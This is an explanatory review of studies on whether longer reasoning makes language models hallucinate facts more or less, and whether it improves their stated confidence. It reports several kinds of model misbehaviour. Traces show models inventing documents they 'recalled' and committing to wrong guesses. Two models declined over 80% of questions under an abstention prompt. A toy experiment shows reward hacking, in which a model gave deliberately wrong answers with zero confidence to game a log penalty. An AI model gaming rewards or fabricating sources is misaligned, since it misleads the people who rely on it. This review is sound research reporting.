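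Ma and Hewitt used reinforcement learning on TriviaQA questions to train gpt-oss-20b to think about trivia, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on TriviaQA and from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions. Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own successful traces raised the TriviaQA score only to 63.8%.

The researchers saw little improvement in the trained model's reasoning, but it often reached the right answer sooner. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model produced a trace that raised Rabindranath Tagore as a possibility and ended with an invented Pakistani writer called Abdul Hamid. After training, the trace contained only the answer, Rudyard Kipling.

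Training raised accuracy on SimpleQA, which tests obscure facts, only from 3.5% to 4.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither this training nor MARGO rewards a model for abstaining when it cannot recall a fact.

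## Does longer thinking produce more wrong answers?

Many reasoning models let the user choose whether and how long they think. Some thinking helps most models recall facts, so more thinking might help further. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, by Zhao, Hooi and Ng, tests this on 14 reasoning models, including o3-mini, o4-mini, GPT-5 mini, gpt-oss-20b and three of the models distilled from R1. The paper first appeared in September 2025, and a later revision includes experiments that ran until March 2026.

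The researchers used three closed-book tests: 800 questions from SimpleQA, 600 from the closed-book part of FACTS, and all 824 from FRAMES. A FRAMES question usually combines several facts, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Pablo Picasso died. GPT-4o mini graded the answers, and its grades differed from human ones in two of the 300 cases the researchers checked.

### Three ways to make a model think longer

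OpenAI's models and xAI's Grok-3 mini have an effort setting, such as low, medium or high. Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 take a budget, which is a target number of thinking tokens. For the Qwen3 and R1-distilled models, the researchers used "budget forcing", in which software added the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop thinking, to make it continue. It did this up to 12 times per question.

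The researchers asked most of the models to answer only if they were sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined over 80% of the questions when given this instruction, so the researchers removed it for those two. They also told Claude to use its whole thinking budget. The results for these two models therefore can't be compared directly with the rest, but each model's results can be compared across thinking lengths.

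### From no thinking to a little

Six of the models can run with thinking off or close to it. The table shows their SimpleQA results without thinking and then with a small amount of it, about 190 to 620 tokens on average. The first three pairs of figures are percentages of all questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 → 22.1 | 82.4 → 40.6 | 2.6 → 37.3 | 85 → 65 |
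| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 → 3.3 | 77.1 → 30.0 | 19.1 → 66.7 | 95 → 90 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0 → 3.4 | 48.6 → 33.1 | 47.4 → 63.5 | 92 → 91 |
| GPT-5 | 20.1 → 41.4 | 24.5 → 14.9 | 55.4 → 43.7 | 55 → 26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 → 22.4 | 29.1 → 48.1 | 58.3 → 29.5 | 70 → 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 → 25.9 | 37.5 → 46.3 | 39.5 → 27.8 | 62 → 64 |

A little thinking halved GPT-5 mini's wrong answers and cut Qwen3-8B's by more than half. But Qwen3-8B did not get more questions right. Nearly all of its improvement came from abstaining, and nine in ten of the answers it still gave were wrong. With thinking off, it answered four in five questions despite being told to answer only when sure, so thinking seems to have helped it follow that instruction rather than recall more facts.

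By contrast, Gemini 2.5 Flash's share of wrong answers rose from 29.1% to 48.1%. Its error rate among the questions it attempted hardly changed, so it gave more wrong answers because it answered more questions. Its share of right answers also rose by almost 10 percentage points, which may make the extra errors acceptable to some users. Claude Sonnet 4 also gave more wrong answers, but its prompt changed along with its thinking, and the instruction to use every token may have affected the result.

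Thinking helped accuracy much more on FRAMES, where a model has to combine the facts it recalls. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 14.6% to 64.9%, and even Qwen3-8B's roughly doubled, from 8.3% to 17.0%.

The abstention prompt had at least as large an effect as thinking. Under a plain prompt with thinking on, Qwen3-8B's wrong-answer rate on SimpleQA was above 90%, three times the rate in the table. The rates for o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash were above 70%. Anyone comparing published results on thinking needs to know whether the prompt invited the model to abstain.

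### From a little thinking to a lot

Once a model was thinking at all, thinking longer improved its accuracy only slightly. o4-mini used more than eight times as many tokens at high effort as at low effort, but its accuracy stayed almost the same on all three tests. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained 3 to 5 points on FRAMES between low and medium effort and nothing more at high effort. Claude Sonnet 4 gained less than 2 points while its average thinking length nearly tripled.

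The two Gemini models gained over 6 points on SimpleQA as their thinking budgets grew from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but did not improve further at 2,048. Much of the gain came from letting the models finish reasoning that a very small budget often cut off.

Wrong answers changed much more than accuracy. These are the largest changes on SimpleQA, in percentage points:

| Model | How its thinking lengthened | Change in wrong answers |
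|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Low to high effort | about +25 |
| GPT-5 mini | 300 to 3,300 tokens | about +15 |
| o3-mini | Low to high effort | about +12 |
| GPT-5 | Low to high effort | about +9 |
| Grok-3 mini | Low to high effort | −4.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 530 to 1,580 tokens | about −12 |

Three of the four models with large increases are small. But GPT-5 mini still gave fewer wrong answers at high effort (roughly 56%) than with almost no thinking (82.4%). It did better with a short period of thinking than at either extreme.

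Longer thinking did not always produce more wrong answers. o4-mini's wrong-answer rate showed no consistent trend, and neither did the rates of most models whose thinking the researchers lengthened with "Wait". R1-Distill-Qwen-14B gave fewer wrong answers, but still more than Qwen3-8B or the distilled Llama model. Grok-3 mini's improvement is less certain because a 4.4-point drop on 800 questions could partly be chance, but its wrong-answer rate also fell by 8 points on FACTS.

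The word "Wait", used to lengthen thinking, also suggests that something may be wrong. That could have made the distilled Qwen model more likely to abstain. If so, it is unclear why the same word did not reduce wrong answers in the other models.

### New guesses and new abstentions

To find out where the changes came from, Zhao and colleagues compared each model's responses to the same questions at two thinking lengths. When a model answered a question wrongly at only one length, they checked whether its other response was a correct answer or an abstention.

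When gpt-oss-20b moved from low to high reasoning effort, 95.0% of its new wrong answers on SimpleQA were to questions it had previously declined. On the other two tests, the share was over 85%. So longer thinking mostly added wrong answers by leading the model to guess where it had earlier said "I don't know", and rarely by changing a right answer to a wrong one.

When longer thinking reduced wrong answers, it was usually because models abstained instead. Of the wrong answers that disappeared when Grok-3 mini thought for longer, 93.1% became abstentions and only 6.9% became right answers. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, 88.8% became abstentions. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception on FRAMES, where 71.5% became right answers. It had been answering before its reasoning was complete, and the larger thinking budget let it finish.

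The comparison does not explain why longer thinking makes one model guess and another abstain. Zhao and colleagues leave that open.

Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar pattern in s1.1, the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, on mathematical problems that lack the information needed to solve them. They stopped its thinking after a set number of tokens, from 512 to 4,096, and made it answer. With more tokens, it solved more of the answerable problems, but it declined the unanswerable ones no more often on one test and less often on another.

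They suspect that training rewards cause the bias, but s1.1 learned from example traces, so it could only have acquired such a bias by copying it from them. Neither study tested this.

### How a guess becomes an answer

The reasoning traces suggest how a model's reasoning can lead it to guess. One SimpleQA question asks when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of the AAAI, an artificial intelligence society. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b considered 2011, 2012 and 2014, expressed uncertainty, and replied that it didn't know.

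At high effort, the model went through 2008 and 2004 before suggesting that the year was "maybe" 2005. To support 2005, it wrote that his CV might list the fellowship under that year, and later that it "recalled" the society's own list of fellows with his name on it. It had no access to either document. It repeatedly noted that it was not certain and that the prompt required certainty, but it ended "fairly sure" and answered 2005. The right answer is 1993, which the model had ruled out early in the trace by inventing a starting date of 2001 for the fellowships.

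Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for evidence that supports what they already believe. A trace on a FRAMES question shows it more clearly. The task was to name the main villain of a game that the developer of *Tiny Tina's Wonderlands* had released ten years earlier. At high effort, gpt-oss-20b assumed that *Wonderlands* came out in 2024 and settled on a 2014 game and a villain called "The Ark". Near the end it came across the correct pair of games, from 2012 and 2022, but rejected them, writing that 2022 "is not 10 years prior". It then answered "The Ark" instead of the correct answer, Handsome Jack.

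Gemini 2.5 Flash did something similar with a question about the bond that the financier Jeffrey Epstein posted in July 2006. With a budget of 256 tokens, it ran out before settling on a figure and abstained. With 512 tokens, it described an imaginary search in which CNN and *The New York Times* both reported a bond of $2 million, and it gave that figure as its answer. The reference answer is $3,000.

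Zhao and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate a pattern. Their only systematic evidence for it is a measure of where the final wrong answer first appears in gpt-oss-20b's traces. On SimpleQA, it first appeared 45.7% of the way through at low effort and 17.2% of the way through at high effort. They take this to mean that at high effort the wrong answer appears earlier and the model spends the rest of the trace reinforcing it.

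These percentages depend on the length of the trace, however. gpt-oss-20b's high-effort traces were over eight times as long as its lower-effort ones, so the wrong answer probably appeared later in absolute terms, about three times as many tokens in, even though that was only 17.2% of the way through. The model did write much more after first mentioning it. The wrong answer also recurred more often in longer traces, but so would any word the model kept discussing.

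A small experiment with models that answer questions about images gives some support to the idea that repetition increases confidence. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) describes asking a model to reason and answer several times in a row, with all its earlier text kept in context. After one round, the probability it assigned to its answer rose to nearly 100%, but its accuracy did not improve. In ordinary reasoning traces, models also tended to be more confident in a wrong answer the more often they had mentioned it. The models and task were different, so the result makes the explanation more plausible for gpt-oss-20b but does not prove it.

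The invented details may also be an effect of the model's inclination to answer rather than its cause. The model might have given the same answer without them, just as the false facts that Gekhman and colleagues found in failed traces need not have caused the failures. Researchers could test this by deleting the invented details from a trace and checking whether the model goes back to abstaining.

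### Many short attempts instead of one long one

A developer can also use extra computation by asking a model the same question several times and taking the most common answer. Zhao and colleagues tried this on five models with up to 15 attempts per question, keeping GPT-5 mini and o3-mini at low effort.

Accuracy again hardly changed, apart from a gain of 4 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash on SimpleQA. But wrong answers fell in all five models, by about 8 points for GPT-5 mini, 5 for o3-mini and over 15 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. GPT-5 mini and o3-mini were the two models that had given more wrong answers when they thought for longer.

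Most of this improvement also came from abstention. The table shows the outcomes, in percentages, for the SimpleQA questions that each model got wrong with one attempt but not with 15.

| Model | Became an abstention | Became a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 73.9 | 26.1 |
| o3-mini | 79.6 | 20.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.1 | 43.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.7 | 3.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 92.6 | 7.4 |

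The contrast between voting and longer thinking fits the confirmation-bias explanation. Separate attempts can't build on each other's guesses, so a guess that appears in only one of them loses the vote. In a single long trace, the guess stays in the context and the model can keep building on it. However, the two experiments differ in other ways, and voting on 15 attempts takes about 15 times as much computation as making one.

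### A limit on what thinking can add

Zhao and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why thinking adds so little accuracy on obscure facts. They consider facts that nobody could work out from the question or from general patterns, like the arbitrary birthdays in Kalai and colleagues' theorem. Everything a model writes while thinking comes from the model itself, so if training left no trace of a particular birthday in its parameters, the model cannot recover it by writing more text.

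The formal version uses mutual information, written *I*(*X*; *Y*), which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. For a question *c*, let *A* be the correct answer, *M* the trained model, *T* all the text the model produces while thinking, and *R* its final response. Then

*I*(*A*; *R* | *c*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *T* | *c*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *M* | *c*)

The response can't contain more information about the correct answer than the thinking does, and the thinking can't contain more than the model already has. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a standard result that processing data cannot add information about its source. The limit applies to any amount of thinking and to voting on many attempts.

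A second standard result, Fano's inequality, turns this into a limit on accuracy. If there are *m* equally likely answers, then

P(not right) ≥ 1 − (*I*(*A*; *M* | *c*) + 1) / log₂ *m*

Abstentions count as failures here. Suppose a question has 1,000 equally likely answers and the model has stored nothing about it. The mutual information is 0 and log₂ 1,000 is about 9.97, so the model must fail at least 1 − 1/9.97 ≈ 90% of the time, however long it thinks.

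The bound is loose. A model with no information can only guess, and a guess among 1,000 answers fails 99.9% of the time. With only two possible answers, the formula gives an uninformative minimum failure rate of 0%. The formula is more useful for calculating the minimum information a model needs to have stored. To be right half the time on the 1,000-answer question, a model would need at least about 4 bits of information about the answer.

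Real questions are often easier than this because some answers are more likely than others. A model that has never encountered a particular Finnish engineer can still guess his nationality from his name. Zhao and colleagues give a version of the bound for such cases, which weakens as the answer becomes easier to guess.

The theorem limits accuracy but not willingness to answer, since the model can still abstain. If it does answer, a further result gives the consequence:

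wrong-answer rate ≥ attempt rate − (*I*(*A*; *M* | *c*) + 1) / log₂ *m*

In the 1,000-answer example, a model that attempts 20% of such questions must get at least about 10% of all the questions wrong, and one that attempts 80% must get at least about 70% wrong. The mathematics doesn't explain why longer thinking would move a model from 20% to 80%. Zhao and colleagues say explicitly that the link between longer thinking and more attempts is an observation.

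The theorem alone also doesn't explain the flat accuracy scores, because it counts everything in the parameters, including facts the model can't easily retrieve. GPT-5 mini had stored most of the Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues tested, and thinking helped it recall about half of those it had otherwise missed. Recovering the rest through longer thinking would be consistent with the theorem. Experiments show that this usually doesn't happen, most likely because a few hundred tokens are enough to retrieve most of the facts that thinking can help recall. And because the theorem's limit applies to every model, it can't explain why o4-mini gained nothing while Gemini 2.5 Pro gained several points.

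### Thinking with a search tool

The limit does not apply if the model can look things up, because a search engine supplies information that the parameters lack. Zhao and colleagues tested this on 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, which is designed to require difficult searches. In one question, the model must name an animated film from the 1980s. The only other clue is that the author of an article about the film shares a name with the winner of an architecture medal.

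With a search tool, more thinking raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut its wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. The model attempted slightly more questions, and the share of attempts it got wrong fell from 29% to 13%. Without the tool, using nearly 20 times as many thinking tokens did not improve its accuracy, and its wrong answers rose by over 10 percentage points.

Longer thinking can therefore make the same model more or less reliable, depending on whether it has new information to reason about. Some of the gain with the search tool may come from extra searches rather than extra reasoning, since a model that works for longer can do more of both.

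### Later results on small models

Artificial Analysis has tested several models at more than one level of thinking, which gives an independent check. The figures below come from its *AA-Omniscience* page as of early 2026. They are percentages of all 6,000 questions, converted from the company's hallucination rate. The last column combines abstentions with partly right answers.

| Model | Thinking | Right | Wrong | Neither |
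|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Minimal | 18.2 | 72.3 | 9.5 |
| | Medium | 22.2 | 33.0 | 44.8 |
| | High | 24.0 | 41.1 | 34.9 |
| GPT-5 nano | Medium | 16.1 | 41.0 | 42.9 |
| | High | 18.3 | 46.0 | 35.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Low | 14.2 | 74.3 | 11.5 |
| | High | 15.5 | 79.5 | 5.0 |
| Amazon Nova 2.0 Lite | Off | 13.5 | 72.6 | 13.9 |
| | Low | 15.9 | 66.9 | 17.2 |
| | Medium | 18.3 | 73.9 | 7.8 |
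| GPT-5 | Minimal | 28.1 | 62.0 | 9.9 |
| | Low | 37.4 | 47.5 | 15.1 |
| | High | 40.7 | 48.7 | 10.6 |

GPT-5 mini repeats the pattern that Zhao and colleagues found. Its wrong answers fall steeply once it starts thinking and rise again at high effort. Nova 2.0 Lite, a low-cost model, shows the same pattern with smaller changes. All four small models get slightly more answers right at their highest setting than at the one below it. But for each extra right answer, GPT-5 mini gives nearly five extra wrong ones, and gpt-oss-20b gives almost four.

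gpt-oss-20b's increase is only about 5 points here, against 25 in the tests by Zhao and colleagues. It had far fewer abstentions to lose, because at low effort it was already answering nearly nine questions in ten. The size of the effect therefore depends on how cautious the model is to begin with, which the prompt can change.

For the large GPT-5, wrong answers rise by only about 1 point between low and high effort. Its hallucination rate, as Artificial Analysis defines it, rises from 76% to 82%, but mostly because it gets more questions right.

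Thinking doesn't always make small models guess more. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which gave many more wrong answers with thinking on in the SimpleQA comparison, gave fewer on this test, 53% compared with 69% with thinking off. Claude 4.5 Haiku gained almost 4 points of accuracy from thinking, while its wrong answers stayed at about 21% to 22%. In current large models, the highest effort setting seems to add very little recall over the one below it. On the version of the test that Artificial Analysis introduced in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% right at its highest setting and 67% at the next one down.

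When a test supplies the facts, the length of thinking seems to matter less. *HalluWorld* (2026) asked large models about a simulated grid world. GPT-5.5's overall hallucination rate stayed between 4.8% and 5.0% at every thinking setting from none to high. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose slightly, from 7.2% with thinking off to 8.1% at the maximum, mainly because it did worse on questions about cause and effect.

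The clearest contrary result comes from *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026), a set of more than 60,000 plausible but fictitious names, such as the conference "Methods in Intelligent Human", made by recombining parts of real ones. Jung and Gonen asked models whether each named thing exists, what it means, and when and where it arose, and counted any response that treated it as real as a hallucination.

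gpt-oss-20b, the model that deteriorated most in the study by Zhao and colleagues, improved when it thought for longer. Averaged over the four kinds of question, its hallucination rate on invented technical terms fell from about 47% at low effort to 29% at medium effort. On invented names of events, places and works, it fell from 51% to 42%. However, Jung and Gonen counted only responses that reached a final answer, and at medium and high effort the model often ran out of tokens first. If it was most likely to run out on the questions where it was still hunting for a plausible answer, leaving those out would make medium effort look better than it was.

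*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, October 2026) reported the opposite for things that do exist but are too new for the model to know. Its 300 questions are about features of the video game *Minecraft* that the game's wiki first documented after March 2025, and it tested 13 models with thinking on and off. When the models had no documents to consult, thinking made 8 of them significantly less likely to admit that they didn't know, and none more likely. The average fall was 14 points.

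With thinking on, most of the lost admissions of ignorance were replaced by denials that the thing asked about exists. Thakur and colleagues asked how much protection copper horse armour gives. Qwen3 32B, with thinking on and wiki pages to read, replied that there was no such item, so it would give 0 points. The correct answer is 4. The researchers count such denials as failures because a model can't know that nobody has added an item since its training ended. Their finding about thinking changes under a more lenient rule that accepts denials as abstentions.

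Denials may also help explain why the two studies disagree. If longer thinking makes a model more likely to conclude that an unfamiliar name is fictitious, it will do better on PhantomBench, where every name is fictitious, and worse on DeclineCraft, where every name is real. An obscure engineer is more like the copper armour than like a PhantomBench name, because he exists even if the model hasn't heard of him. But DeclineCraft compares thinking with no thinking, rather than longer with shorter thinking, so it can't show whether gpt-oss-20b improved because it became more likely to call names fictitious.

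## Does reasoning make a model's stated confidence more accurate?

A false answer does less harm if the model marks it as doubtful, because the user then knows to check it. Two studies from mid-2025 seem to disagree about whether reasoning helps models do this. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, found that reasoning models state their confidence more accurately than non-reasoning models. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, found that reasoning models are usually overconfident and become more so when they think for longer.

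### Getting a confidence figure and scoring it

The simplest way to get a confidence figure from a model is to ask for one. Mei and colleagues asked for a number between 0 and 100 with each answer. In their main tests, Yoon and colleagues had models choose one of ten grades, from "Almost no chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%).

A tester with access to a model's token probabilities can also estimate its confidence by averaging them over the answer. This works badly after a reasoning trace. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a model usually commits to an answer while thinking, which inflates the probability of the answer that follows. A model that has just written "so it must be 1908" will almost certainly give 1908 as its answer, whether or not the year is right.

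Expected calibration error (ECE) can be zero even if a model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, so researchers also use two other scores. The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1 / *N*) × Σ (confidence − outcome)²

The other score, AUROC, measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

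Suppose three models each answer 100 questions and get 50 right:

| Model | Confidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% for every answer | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| B | 90% for 50 answers, of which 45 are right; 10% for the rest, of which 5 are right | 0 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| C | 95% for every right answer; 85% for every wrong one | 45 points | 0.36 | 1.00 |

Models A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but A's confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. Model C is badly overconfident, yet a user who knew to check every answer with a stated confidence below 90% would catch all its errors. A developer could correct C's overconfidence by relabelling its confidence levels, but no relabelling would make A's confidence useful for finding errors.

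Damani and colleagues found a case close to Model A. They trained a probe to judge whether a 7-billion-parameter model's answers were right. On SimpleQA, the probe had an ECE of only 12 points but an AUROC of 0.51.

ECE also depends on how hard the test is. The same model's stated confidence was 85% to 100% on everything. Its ECE was 9 points on a common-sense test where it got 91% of the questions right, and 88 points on SimpleQA, where it got 12% right.

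### Evidence that thinking helps

Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with chat models of the same family, all with about 32 billion parameters. They used 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and NonambigQA (unambiguous questions from Natural Questions), as well as harder multiple-choice tests. The table gives results on the factual questions for five of the six comparisons, with the chat model's result first. ECE is in points.

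| Reasoning model | Chat model | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen | Qwen2.5-Instruct | 12.9 → 4.2 | 0.769 → 0.782 | 29.7 → 19.5 | 0.720 → 0.749 |
| OR1-Preview | Qwen2.5-Instruct | 12.9 → 5.2 | 0.769 → 0.795 | 29.7 → 21.9 | 0.720 → 0.759 |
| QwQ | Qwen2.5-Instruct | 12.9 → 6.3 | 0.769 → 0.807 | 29.7 → 22.6 | 0.720 → 0.757 |
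| GLM-Z1 | GLM-4 | 8.4 → 2.9 | 0.675 → 0.777 | 24.6 → 20.9 | 0.643 → 0.721 |
| EXAONE-Deep | EXAONE-3.5-Instruct | 13.0 → 10.4 | 0.749 → 0.763 | 30.2 → 28.8 | 0.721 → 0.743 |

The reasoning models' stated confidence was more accurate in every comparison. Greater knowledge doesn't explain this, since four of the five answered fewer NonambigQA questions correctly than their chat counterparts. The chat version of Qwen2.5 gave more than 80% of its TriviaQA answers a confidence of around 85% or 95%, while the distilled version used a wider range.

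Across all the tests, Yoon and colleagues report that the reasoning model won on every measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. Six of the 36 should be disregarded because the published scores for the sixth model, Qwen3-32B with thinking on, are identical to QwQ's on every test, which suggests a copying mistake.

To see where the improvement came from, the researchers interrupted traces at regular intervals and asked for an answer and a confidence grade. The reasoning models became steadily better calibrated as their traces progressed, while the chat models did not improve or got worse. In one trace, R1-Distill-Qwen was asked which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500. It answered Cleisthenes throughout, but its confidence rose when the trace stated that he had created the council, fell when it brought up Pericles, and rose again when it ruled Pericles out.

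The researchers then used GPT-4.1 to remove one ingredient at a time from this model's traces and had the model answer again from the edited text.

| Trace | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 4.2 | 0.782 | 19.5 | 0.749 |
| Without reasoning about confidence | 6.3 | 0.763 | 18.7 | 0.718 |
| Without phrases such as "maybe" | 10.9 | 0.837 | 26.2 | 0.784 |
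| Without alternatives and backtracking | 16.1 | 0.734 | 34.1 | 0.728 |
| No trace | 15.0 | 0.689 | 35.9 | 0.618 |

When alternatives and backtracking were removed from the reasoning trace, expected calibration error (ECE) was about as high as with no trace. This makes sense because the edited trace contained only the points in favour of the final answer. Explicit reasoning about confidence made much less difference.

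Removing the expressions of doubt made the model more overconfident but better at ranking its answers by how likely they were to be right. On TriviaQA, it gave almost every answer a confidence of either 95% or 65%, and the answers at 95% were generally right. Yoon and colleagues attribute the better ranking to the model's use of only two confidence levels. But merging neighbouring levels raises AUROC only if the finer levels had tended to rank wrong answers above right ones, so some of the doubts in the original traces may have been misplaced.

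Reasoning training does not seem to be necessary for these gains. Three chat models also improved when given three of the distilled model's traces as examples to follow. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 15.0 to 2.9 points, and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796. The other two improved less on both measures.

### Evidence of overconfidence

Mei and colleagues tested four reasoning models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini. Of their five tests, only SimpleQA had open-ended factual questions. The models' stated confidence was often above 85% even for wrong answers. Gemini and o3-mini were the most overconfident, and Claude was the least. Each model answered fewer than 40% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, so stating at least 85% confidence on every question would have given a model an expected calibration error (ECE) above 45 points on that test.

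Each model's expected calibration error (ECE) tended to be higher on tests where its accuracy was lower. The correlation was perfect for Gemini (−1) and weakest for Claude (−0.69). A model that states about the same confidence on hard questions as on easy ones would produce this pattern.

The researchers also varied how long o3-mini and Claude thought. On GPQA, a difficult science test, more thinking raised accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only a little and ECE rose much more.

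Mei and colleagues then looked only at questions that a model got wrong at every thinking length. From the lowest setting to the highest, ECE on these questions rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. Accuracy on them is zero, so ECE equals average confidence, which means o3-mini became 7 points more confident in its wrong answers. This fits the growing commitment to early guesses in gpt-oss-20b's long traces. The paper does not report whether confidence in right answers also rose. If it rose by more than 7 points, o3-mini may have become better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, even as it became more overconfident.

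Having models review their own reasoning gave mixed results. A fresh copy of each model read the first copy's trace and estimated the chance that the first copy's answer was right. When told to look for flaws, R1 and o3-mini became better calibrated, especially on SimpleQA, but Claude became more overconfident. In one example, o3-mini lowered its confidence in a wrong chemistry answer from 95% to 75%.

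Looking for flaws might simply lower confidence in every answer, which would reduce ECE on a hard test without identifying the errors. On StrategyQA, an easier test, the harshest version of the instruction made average calibration slightly worse, which hints at this effect. The study doesn't include a ranking score, which would have settled the question.

### Why the two studies disagree

Yoon and colleagues tested whether reasoning models are better calibrated than non-reasoning ones, while Mei and colleagues tested only reasoning models. Their only non-reasoning comparison is a published figure for an early version of GPT-4 on a multiple-choice test. A reasoning model can be less overconfident than its non-reasoning counterpart and still be badly overconfident. R1-Distill-Qwen, for example, had an ECE of almost 20 points on NonambigQA and rarely chose a confidence grade below 55%.

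The way of asking for confidence explains more of the disagreement. Yoon and colleagues repeated their tests with the ten verbal grades stripped of their percentages, and again with a bare number. Here are the results for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and then R1-Distill-Qwen-32B:

| Form of the confidence | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten grades with percentages | 12.9 → 4.2 | 0.769 → 0.782 | 29.7 → 19.5 | 0.720 → 0.749 |
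| Ten grades in words only | 9.9 → 5.9 | 0.756 → 0.762 | 25.9 → 21.9 | 0.705 → 0.736 |
| A bare number | 19.5 → 18.4 | 0.735 → 0.806 | 37.4 → 38.0 | 0.672 → 0.770 |

When asked to state its confidence as a bare number, as in Mei and colleagues' study, the distilled model was about as overconfident as its chat counterpart. On NonambigQA, GLM-Z1 had a higher expected calibration error (ECE) than its counterpart, at 30.6 points against 21.7. But every reasoning model was still better than its counterpart at giving correct answers higher confidence than incorrect ones, which calibration error does not measure.

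With the ten grades, the distilled model's advantage is mainly in calibration. Its lead in ranking disappeared when the researchers sampled its words with some randomness, as users of such models usually do. Its AUROC fell to 0.767 on TriviaQA and 0.716 on NonambigQA, just below the chat model's scores, but its ECE was still clearly lower. The sense in which this model expresses confidence better therefore depends on how the user asks.

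The two studies largely agree that calibration does not keep improving as reasoning gets very long. Yoon and colleagues found that extending a trace by adding "Wait" did not reliably help. Some reasoning helps a model find reasons for doubt, but on SimpleQA, more of it seems to make calibration worse.

### Training a small model to state its confidence

R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is the only distilled model for which either study lists scores. Yoon and colleagues compared models of different sizes on NonambigQA and found that the advantage of reasoning models grew with size. A small distilled model may therefore gain less from thinking than the 32-billion-parameter one, but the study reports no detailed scores for smaller models. OpenAI has not disclosed o3-mini's size, so its result can't serve as evidence about small models.

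Damani and colleagues provide more direct evidence about small models, though not distilled ones. They trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning in two ways. The first used the ordinary reward, for right answers only. In the second, the model also had to analyse its uncertainty and state a confidence, and the reward included a Brier penalty:

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

Here *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *q* is the stated confidence. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right. If it states 90% confidence, it scores 0.99 when right and −0.81 when wrong, an average of −0.27. If it states 30%, it scores an average of 0.09.

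A model that states its true chance *p* of being right earns a reward of *p*² on average. This increases with *p*, so the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Some other penalties, such as the logarithmic one, lack this property. With a logarithmic penalty, a model unsure of its answer can earn more by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. In a toy prediction task, a model trained with this penalty did so almost every time, and its accuracy was 0%. This did not happen when the researchers tried the logarithmic penalty on real questions.

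The training questions came with paragraphs of text, but the researchers sometimes removed the paragraphs needed to answer them. The table shows how well the results carried over to closed-book questions, with accuracy as a percentage and ECE in points.

| Model | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA ECE | SimpleQA AUROC | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.5 | 81 | 0.50 | 57.8 | 37 | 0.51 |
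| Ordinary reward | 12.4 | 88 | 0.50 | 62.2 | 38 | 0.50 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 12.1 | 34 | 0.60 | 60.8 | 6 | 0.73 |

Damani and colleagues conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning damages calibration. After this training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 40 to 46 points on six tests unlike the training questions. The model was already extremely overconfident before training, so most of the error was not caused by the training. In repeat experiments, ECE hardly changed for OLMo-2-7B (48 before and after) or Qwen3-8B (28 before, 29 after).

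The Brier penalty worked very well on TriviaQA. On SimpleQA it removed more than half of the calibration error, but confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones poorly. At an AUROC of 0.60, a wrong answer would get higher confidence than a right one about 40% of the time, if ties are split evenly.

The penalty also did not reduce the number of wrong answers. Because *p*² is never negative, the model loses nothing by making even a hopeless guess, provided it states a suitably low confidence. Asked who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018, the model with the ordinary reward answered Laurence C. Smith with 100% confidence. The model with the Brier penalty answered David W. Schiedek with 25% confidence, and noted that he was not well known in the field. The winner was Annick Bricaud. Yu and colleagues point out that a system can recognise its uncertainty and still give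 an answer it should have withheld.

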